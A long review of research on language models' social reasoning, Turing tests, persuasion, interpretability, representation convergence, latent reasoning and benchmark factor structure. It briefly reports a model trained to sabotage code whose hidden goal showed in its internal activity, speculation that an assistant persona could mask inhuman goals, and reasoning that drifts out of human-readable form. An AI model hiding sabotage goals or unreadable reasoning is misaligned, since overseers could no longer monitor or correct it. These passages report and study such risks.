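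These models are all old, but the distinction also appears in tests with stories. *SimpleToM* (2024) has three kinds of question about each story. For a story like that of Mary and the mouldy crisps, the questions would be whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or complain, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 answered 99.4% of the knowledge questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions, where guessing would get half right. So the model usually expected characters to act on facts that it had just recognized they did not know.

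Reminding the model what the character knew raised its score on the behaviour questions to 63.2%, so much of its failure came from not using information it could already work out. But help with one skill did not always improve another. After seeing an answered example from a similar story, the model got 66% of the behaviour questions right, while its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26% to 14%. Saxena and colleagues tested only small models, with at most about 20 billion parameters, and these remained poor at following how beliefs change over time.

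In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in a game between an employee and an employer. The model played the employee and chose whether to work or shirk, while a program played the employer and chose whether to inspect. The program adapted to what the player seemed to expect, so a player who fell into a pattern lost points. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points with the ordinary instructions. When the researchers had it predict the employer's choice first and based its move on that prediction, it averaged 27.8, about as well as people did. With the ordinary instructions, GPT-5, which reasons at length without being told to, also did about as well as people.

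DeepSeek and Gemini both earned more in this game when they made predictions, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Groups of players that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more. So making predictions may have helped partly by breaking up the models' habits, not just by pushing them to use what they knew. GPT-5's results in rock-paper-scissors are better evidence of adaptation. It faced three programs that reasoned about their opponent to different depths, adjusted its play to each, and did better than the human players.

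Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models create beliefs in characters instead of inferring them. A model might have to make a character believe that an object was in the kitchen when it was in the lobby. It could do this by letting her see the object in the kitchen, sending her out and then moving it to the lobby. Harder tasks involved one character's beliefs about another's beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

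GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants. The comparison with humans is rough because they dragged objects around a screen while the models worked in text. GPT-5 did about as well at creating false beliefs as at answering questions about them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much worse at creating them.

Even GPT-5 was less consistent than people when the same task moved from, say, a hospital to a wedding reception, although the setting should not affect what a character can see. Like the people, all the models had more trouble creating false beliefs than true ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the results show that the gap between predicting and acting can shrink a great deal while remaining in some models.

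### A Turing test with two witnesses

In Turing's own test, a person tries to catch the machine out. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a version in which an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed 1,023 games.

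Some models received only basic instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with information about the game and recent news. Others were also told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used some slang, usually wrote fewer than five words and knew little about the world. The program delayed each reply to imitate reading, thinking and typing. For comparison, some interrogators talked to ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

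| System | How often students chose it as the human | How often Prolific users did | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona convinced interrogators that it was human more often than the real people did. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't just guessing, although some judged it to be human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude.

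Jones and Bergen think the models' need for the persona matters little, because developers could train a model to behave that way by default. But the researchers had tried five prompts and picked the one that worked best. Knowing that a bored teenager would be more convincing than a helpful assistant takes social understanding, which the researchers supplied. The model kept up the act in reply to whatever a stranger wrote, which is still impressive.

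*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that recent tests of this kind are too short and simple, and that a machine should never score above 50%. An interrogator who picks the machine as the human 73% of the time can evidently tell the two apart, but mislabels them. This is a good reason not to call GPT-4.5 indistinguishable from a person, though the objection does not make the model's performance less convincing to the people who took part.

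The interrogators also made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they made strange remarks or tried to override the model's instructions, so trained interrogators might catch more machines. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human, which means a machine has to hide some of its abilities to pass. As French complained, the test measures likeness to people. Passing it shows that a model can imitate a person in a short written conversation, which falls well short of general intelligence.

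### Persuading people

Persuasion is a more practical test of how well a model deals with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

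The human persuaders had strong incentives. The elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion, in points, compared with control | AI's lead in points |
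|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use an average across experiments. Before coaching, the debaters were 6.0 points behind the AI they had faced.

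The AI probably won by giving more information, not by understanding its listeners better. It wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Across all groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did, so people seem to have responded to the amount of information whether or not it was true.

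Even the restricted AI did as well as some of the best debaters in the world. Its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the debaters, so it had more chances to make its case, but it still had to answer each person's objections sensibly. The task seems to reward information more than tact, since human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

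Another experiment measured donations of real money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, although people who have just been persuaded may rate a conversation partner highly on everything.

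These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The experiments also involved paid volunteers writing to strangers about matters that cost them at most £1. Gaining a colleague's trust over several years may require abilities that people hardly need in a 14-minute chat.

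### What training on text explains

The studies of Nicaraguan signers suggest that people build theory of mind partly from language. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes how to test this with a model trained on text. If patterns in text account for people's answers to false-belief questions, theory of mind could in principle come from exposure to language alone. If those patterns only partly account for the answers, people must also be using other experience or an innate ability.

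The results suggest that machines can learn a great deal of social skill from text. But developers also train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, so the skill may not come only from predicting text. Even if text is enough, machines might also be able to learn the skill from other kinds of experience.

None of this shows that a machine must master language and social understanding before it can be generally intelligent. The models learned about people, chemistry and programming from the same text. Understanding what a confused student believes might help a model learn from a textbook that corrects common mistakes, or it might make no difference. GPT-4o could write working programs while its answers about false beliefs were still erratic, so it did not have to master social cognition before it could program. This is a small piece of evidence against the social part of the claim. However,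 GPT-4o did have some social understanding, and it was already fluent in English.

The results better support the view that general competence leads to competence with people. GPT-5 reasons better than earlier models and is also better at turning predictions about others into successful actions. This supports the weaker version of the view, that a capable system can learn to deal with people if it has plenty of data about them. But the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better reasoning, because OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5 on more or better examples of social situations.

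These tests provide almost no evidence about whether general intelligence could arise without language, because every model tested had language. The record-keeping program that beat the language models at rock-paper-scissors is the closest to an exception, but it won only because its opponent always played the same move.

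## Studies of what happens inside language models

A language model may do as well as people on tests of social understanding and still reach its answers in a very different way. To learn how models reach their answers, researchers record the activity inside them and change it to see what happens. The results bear on whether a system that learned from human writing also thinks in human-like ways or only writes as people do.

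### Reading a network's activity

A language model processes text as a series of tokens. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, which its layers update in turn, and the last layer produces probabilities for the next token. Anyone who has the model can record all of these numbers, but a single number usually means little because each artificial neuron takes part in many unrelated tasks.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their company, Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate much of its activity using 30 million "features", few of which are active at any time. They read the passages that activated a feature and gave it a label, such as "Texas". They then traced how features strengthened or weakened one another and drew the main connections as a graph.

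The graph describes the imitation, so it gives only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test that hypothesis by changing the original's activity. When Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had worked out the state before answering "Austin".

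The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and estimate that even these explanations capture a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues' study of addition shows how far a model's method can differ from its own description of it. To add 36 and 59, Claude ran two processes in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other used only the last digits and a memorized fact that the sum of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

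When the researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But when they traced its activity in this longer conversation, they found the same parallel processes as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add through whatever changes to its weights made its predictions more accurate.

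A humanlike explanation is therefore poor evidence of a humanlike process. The process is only partly strange, however, and people can understand it once it is described. People also use memorized single-digit sums and rough estimates, though few would use both at once and combine the results.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. For example, it was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model correctly predicted the year, 1995. That year is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal began, so its last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

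Some of the model's processing also seems to be independent of any particular language. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features computed the opposite in all three cases, while others represented which language to answer in. Features were most similar across languages in the middle layers, and more similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. English was still a kind of default. So a system that has learned almost everything from text doesn't have to do all its reasoning in the words of its prompt.

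### Whether different networks learn the same concepts

People can label these features, perhaps because the model learned from human text. But some concepts may come from the world itself, so any good learner would find them. AlphaZero rediscovered human chess concepts, for example, though chess is a narrow field. If the same happens in many other fields, a machine trained without language might still form concepts much like ours, which would make it less alien and probably easier to teach to talk.

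In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Part of their evidence was that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar or different.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated this comparison with 1,024 pictures and their captions. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with the caption. Researchers can check whether both models put the same items close together, even though the two lists can't be matched number by number. For example, if the picture of a lighthouse is close to the pictures of a harbour and a cliff, its caption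 should be close to their captions.

One common score uses the ten nearest neighbours of each item:

score = average over all items of (neighbours shared by both models ÷ 10)

A score of 1 means the models have every neighbour in common. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, because each item has 1,023 possible neighbours. This score is local because it considers only the items closest to each one, whereas global scores compare the similarities among all the items.

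Gröger and colleagues found two faults in the usual way of comparing models. First, global scores rise when models use longer lists of numbers, even if the lists are random. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 10-layer models gives 100 chances of a lucky match, while comparing two 40-layer models gives 1,600. Large models tend to have both longer lists and more layers, so they can appear to converge when they don't.

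To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the items so that pictures and captions no longer matched, and repeated the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. After many shuffles, they knew what score chance alone would exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is:

corrected score = (observed score − chance threshold) ÷ (1 − chance threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. An observed score of 0.30 would shrink to about 0.07 if the threshold were 0.25, but would hardly change if the threshold were 0.02.

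The correction removed most of the evidence for global convergence. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between one standard global score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected score no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker form of convergence Aristotelian, after Plato's student.

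You, Jang and colleagues dispute how local the agreement is. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links. Larger models shared more of these links, which the researchers interpret as agreement about global structure. However, such a network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. The other shared links are more common than chance would predict, but they have not been shown to increase with model size. So the result from You, Jang and colleagues adds little to the finding of local agreement. They agree with Gröger and colleagues that the distances between items match much less across models.

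Even the local result depends on the test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models became much weaker when the comparison used about a million items instead of 1,024. In a small collection, two models may both put a lighthouse next to a harbour because there is nothing more similar, but in a large one they have to agree on which of a thousand lighthouses is most similar. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer language models when the captions are clean and informative. But a vision model and a language model still agree far less than two models of the same kind.

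*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the patterns by which words affect a model's output mostly match between language and vision models after a single rotation. The researchers took the pattern for a word from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the internal representation of part of an image in a model that handles both pictures and text. This changed which object the second model reported there. The result is impressive because it tests the patterns' effects as well as their arrangement, although the second model had also learned language.

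The source of the shared structure is hard to determine. *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a philosophical critique from 2026, argues that a measured match may be a mere correlation and cannot by itself support claims about the structure of reality. Some of the vision models learned from pictures without captions, so the agreement doesn't come only from language. But people took those pictures and chose what to photograph, which may be a simpler explanation for the agreement. None of these studies includes a machine trained on measurements of heat and metal, whose data would not reflect such choices.

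### Activity that a model can put into words

A machine that shares some concepts with people may still use them differently. People can describe some of what goes on in their heads, such as a plan for dinner, but not how they keep their balance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in Anthropic's Claude models.

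For every word in the model's vocabulary, they looked for the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. They first calculated, for each layer:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

- h is the list of numbers at that layer.
- h_final is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one.
- ∂h_final / ∂h is a table showing how much each number in the final list would change if a number in the earlier list changed slightly.
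- The average covers many positions in a thousand texts, so it reflects what a pattern usually does and not its effect in one sentence.

Combining J with the model's last step, which turns numbers into words, gives one pattern for each word. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activity made up of a small number of these patterns. About 25 patterns are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

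This small part has a large effect on reasoning. A model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has must first identify the animal. The pattern for "spider" became active although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, replacing the pattern produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. One pattern can also serve several purposes. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent.

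Much of what the model does takes place outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model could also break lines of text at about the right length without any number appearing in its J-space, although the number did appear there when someone asked how long a line was.

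The researchers also suppressed the most active patterns across a range of layers. The model could still write fluently, judge whether a text was positive or negative, and answer multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero, and it became worse than a smaller model at translating and summarizing. It did much better at mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

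This is nearly the reverse of what happened to G.S. and S.A., the two men with severe aphasia, who lost much of their grammar but could still reason. The model kept its grammar but lost much of its reasoning. In both cases, fluent language and flexible reasoning were separable. However, the patterns in the J-space are tied to words by definition, so the experiment doesn't show that models can reason without anything like words. If anything, it suggests that much of their flexible reasoning uses concepts that have names.

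The method can't determine how much of the remaining activity is humanlike. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the features outside the J-space mostly concern grammar and bookkeeping. But their method assigns a pattern only to concepts that a single token can name, so it may miss others, and it finds almost nothing readable in roughly the first third of the layers. Even in the middle layers, it sometimes produces words that make no sense to the researchers. These words may be noise, or they may reflect concepts without a short name or something the researchers have failed to recognize.

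### Could a model use concepts that people lack?

Pierucci and colleagues take the last possibility further. They begin their case for concepts beyond human grasp with a counting argument. A network with three switches, each on or off, has 8 possible states. They define a property as any set of states, such as all those in which the first switch is on, so the network has 2⁸, or 256, properties.

The number of properties grows extremely fast. A network with 100 switches has about 10³⁰ states, and the number of properties is 2 raised to that power. If the switches are replaced by numbers that can take infinitely many values, some properties have no finite description. All finite descriptions can be arranged in an endless list, starting with the shortest, and the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every subset of an infinite set.

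Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that real networks store numbers with limited precision and so have a finite number of states. Someone could then describe any property by listing every state that has it, but for most properties the list would be impractically long.

This argument is correct but shows very little about minds. The same calculation applies to the pixels of a television screen, which also have far more possible sets of states than anyone could describe. Nearly all of these sets are arbitrary and play no role in how the television works. Pierucci and colleagues recognize this, and count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and affects what the model does. They say it is an open empirical question whether trained models use representations beyond human concepts.

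Pierucci and colleagues point out that many methods for finding concepts in language models start with a human idea, such as truth or refusal, and search for activity that matches it. Success with these methods can't show that everything in the model matches a human idea. Pierucci and colleagues suggest starting instead with activity that recurs in many contexts and has consistent effects when researchers change it, and then trying to interpret it. If every attempt at interpretation failed while the effects remained stable, the activity would be a candidate for a concept that people lack.

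It would be hard to confirm whether such a candidate was a concept that people cannot grasp or one that nobody has worked out yet. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's games seem to have learned some ideas that were new to them, so an unfamiliar idea may only need a good teacher. But Davidson's argument against wholly untranslatable languages doesn't rule out a few untranslatable concepts.

Training on human text probably makes alien concepts less common, since it teaches a model the distinctions people make. Pierucci and colleagues mention systems that learn from electronic noses, which record how an array of gas sensors responds over time. Such a system may separate smells in ways that no language has words for. A general intelligence that had learned only from instruments would be more likely to have alien concepts than a chatbot would.

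### The assistant and what produces it

Language models also seem to have humanlike characters, and researchers disagree about what produces them. Pierucci and colleagues summarize two views that Marks, Lindsey and Olah discuss. According to the first, the persona selection model, a network that learns to predict text must learn to imitate the many kinds of people and characters that appear in it. Further training then selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. On this view, people can understand the assistant's goals and habits roughly as they understand a person's. If the assistant behaves badly, training has probably given the character a bad trait or selected a worse character.

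The other view is that the assistant is only a role the underlying network plays, and that the network's own goals might be inhuman or impossible to understand. This view is named after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. Marks and his co-authors treat it as one end of a range of hypotheses, so the truth could also lie in between.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of Gurnee and colleagues' work, reports that the J-space already exists before a model is trained to be an assistant. In one example, a user mentions taking a dose of medicine without realizing it is dangerous. Before assistant training, the pattern for "dangerous" became active only when the model began to write its reply, but after training it became active while the model was still reading the message. The training had apparently given the model a point of view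 from which to react to what it read.

This fits the persona selection model well, but an actor who had learned the part thoroughly might show the same activity. When the trained model plays another character, patterns for words such as "fictional" become active at the start of its turn. If an inhuman agent were playing the assistant, researchers might expect a similar signal in ordinary conversations. But the absence of that signal would be only weak evidence against such an agent, because it might not represent its inhuman goals in patterns tied to English words.

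In another experiment, researchers examined a model trained to sabotage code. When it answered ordinary requests for code, patterns for words like "secretly" and "fraud" were active even when its answers looked normal. A hidden goal can therefore be quite easy to recognize in human terms. But the researchers had chosen this goal themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether training ever produces goals that nobody would recognize.

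Neither view implies that general intelligence requires a humanlike character. The persona selection model explains why a system that learned from human text would have one, but makes no prediction about a system that learned from proofs or engines, which would have had no characters to imitate.

### Rewards and the language of reasoning

Training on text tends to make a model express things as people do, but training by reward may not. Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If developers reward only the final answer, a model can earn the reward even when people can't read its reasoning.

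The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company took a language model already trained on a huge amount of text and trained it further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer could check. The model received rewards for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning began and ended. It became much better at mathematics and started to check and revise its own work, but its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages such as English and Chinese.

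For the next version, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the language of the reasoning more consistent, but DeepSeek reported that performance fell slightly. The drop suggests that switching languages sometimes helped, or at least that the added requirement hindered the model. Lindsey and colleagues' findings may explain why switching does so little harm. If the same features represent a concept in several languages, the model may lose little by switching between them while reasoning.

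A small loss in performance is weak evidence that rewards push models towards an alien way of thinking. The mixed-language reasoning still consisted of human words, and a bilingual reader could follow much of it. But the loss does show that developers may have to give up some performance to keep reasoning readable, and a company in a close race might decide not to.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that lets a model do some of its reasoning without producing words. Normally, a model converts a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers into a single token, which is a word or part of a word, and uses that token as its next input. This discards much of the information in the list. With Coconut, the model uses the list itself as the next input, and it can do this several times before it returns to ordinary text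 and gives its answer.

Hao and colleagues tested a small language model that reasoned in lists of numbers instead of words. Compared with the same model reasoning in words, it did better on logic puzzles that required searching through many possible connections, but worse on school mathematics. Their analysis suggested that a list of numbers could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step usually commits the model to one.

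Others have since built language models that run the same layers repeatedly before producing each word, which lets them work longer on a hard problem without writing out intermediate steps. Jolicoeur-Martineau's small puzzle solver also repeats its layers to revise its internal numbers, though it never learned any language.

Coconut itself learned to reason with the help of words. The researchers began with a model trained on written solutions and gradually replaced the written steps with internal ones. When they skipped this gradual transition, the model did much worse. Language may be very useful for learning to reason and less useful afterwards, as Lupyan and colleagues' account of human development would suggest. Or the written solutions may have helped only because they broke each problem into small steps, which a computer could also supply as formal proofs or records of a program running.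 Training one network on written steps and another on formal ones, then removing the steps from both, would help distinguish these explanations.

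## The record of the leading general systems

Coconut was a small research model. The largest commercial models have a much wider range of abilities than any other machines, and their developers announced most of those abilities as they appeared.

### From fluent text to computer use

Fluent writing came first. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue an opening sentence with several coherent paragraphs. Its writing showed a poor grasp of the physical world, and OpenAI noted that it sometimes described fires burning under water. GPT-3, which followed in May 2020, could supply far more facts. Given a few examples, it correctly answered 71% of the questions in a standard trivia test.

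Programming required more than fluent language and factual knowledge. In July 2021, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 had solved none of 164 short programming problems. Codex, a related model further trained on public computer code, solved 29% of them on the first attempt.

Long reasoning came next, and Pachocki dates its first convincing results to mid-2023, when an OpenAI project called RLSlow got language models to form their own chains of thought. OpenAI released a model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024. A month later, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. It completed about 15% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop work on which people managed about 72%. OpenAI's equivalent completed 38% in January 2025. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that reasoning models operate computers, work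 with people and with each other, and carry out research projects.

Language came first in this sequence, as the priority claim would predict. But abilities also arrived roughly in order of the cost of their training data, starting with the cheapest. Text and public code were free and plentiful. Reasoning required problems whose answers a computer could check, and computer use required practice on working desktops. Data for robots are the most expensive, and physical skill is still behind. We can't tell from the sequence alone whether language made the later abilities possible or whether developers began with the material they had most of. The jump from GPT-3 to Codex suggests that fluency was not enough for programming, which also required training on code.

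### Whether abilities rise together

General competence would be unlikely to bring competence with people if abilities were unrelated. Researchers can check whether abilities are related by comparing many models on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

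Psychologists found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain it. The usual way to measure such a pattern is principal component analysis. Researchers rescale all the tests so that each varies equally, then look for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between subjects as possible. This sum is the first component. In the simplest case, where every pair of tests has the same positive correlation:

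share of variance = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

- K is the number of tests.
- r is the correlation between any two of them.

Five unrelated tests would give a share of 20%, since each would account for a fifth of the variation. Five tests with pairwise correlations of 0.71 would give a share of about 77%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first component explains 90% of the variance in 19 language models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. He also cites a 2024 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also found strong common factors. The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a more varied set of recent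 tests.

| Study | Data | Share explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Krakauer, without the effect of release date | The same | 77% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A dataset of model answers called WILD | Almost 70% |
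| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | About 66% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023, models with at least 8 scores | About half |

The first two rows differ because newer models are better at almost everything. Comparing GPT-2 with a model from 2025 would produce high correlations between almost any two tests, even if they measured unrelated abilities. Krakauer therefore estimated how much scores on each benchmark had risen over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below that trend. The common factor was smaller after this correction but still large.

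These figures also depend on the choice of tests. *ADELE technical blog* notes that one early study found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while another found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that do not cover the full range of relevant abilities, a problem that took psychologists decades to address. Hardly any of the benchmarks in these studies require a model to deal with people. The correlations therefore show that models that do well on mathematics, coding or science questions tend to do well on the others, but not that they also have social skill.

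### Two explanations for the common factor

Epoch AI offers two explanations of why one factor captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

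The entailment claim would be most useful in the deep world, where a company could train a model to be better at engineering and expect it to negotiate better without further effort. In the contingent world, the model would improve at negotiating only if someone had also worked on that.

Epoch AI finds a hint of the contingent world, where models' abilities depend on what developers train them for, in the second component of its analysis. That component was only borderline significant, but a colleague immediately recognized the pattern as Claude. Models at one end, mostly Claude models, did well at operating software on their own and worse than expected at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this apparently didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI sees better evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialized training data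 for particular industries, which would be less necessary if general improvement covered everything. However, training on these data might also produce broad improvements.

Krakauer argues that language models are becoming more specialized. He divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks within each. The common factor explained 92% of the variance in the year from March 2023, when developers mostly made models larger, and 64% after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. But the 64% figure comes from only four models. With so few, even random scores would produce a common factor that explained much of the variance, and Krakauer accepts that he cannot confirm the change statistically.

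He also removed the common factor from the scores of all 19 models and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialization under the general factor, but it is mostly a result of arithmetic. The five tests contributed almost equally to the common factor, so the remainders must nearly cancel out across the tests, and their average correlation has to be close to −0.25. Still, competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively related, as did school arithmetic and programming, so there may be separate strengths for hard reasoning and for routine execution.

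### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

The unevenness is easier to see in a single system. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. The benchmark's research-level problems can take a professional mathematician days or weeks.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's benchmarks, consists of turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, how things in the game behave and how to win. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions she needs. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games avoid language and outside knowledge, and human testers could solve all of them. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026.

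Scores have since risen quickly, but they depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of letting the model keep its reasoning and summarize older material. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

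ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Across the levels of reasoning effort tested, Astra scored 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. The higher score is probably the fairer estimate of what the whole system can do, since a person playing a game also remembers what she was just thinking.

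With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. By this measure, a system developed from text prediction learned wordless games from less experience than people needed. This is evidence against the idea that learning from language limits a machine to verbal tasks.

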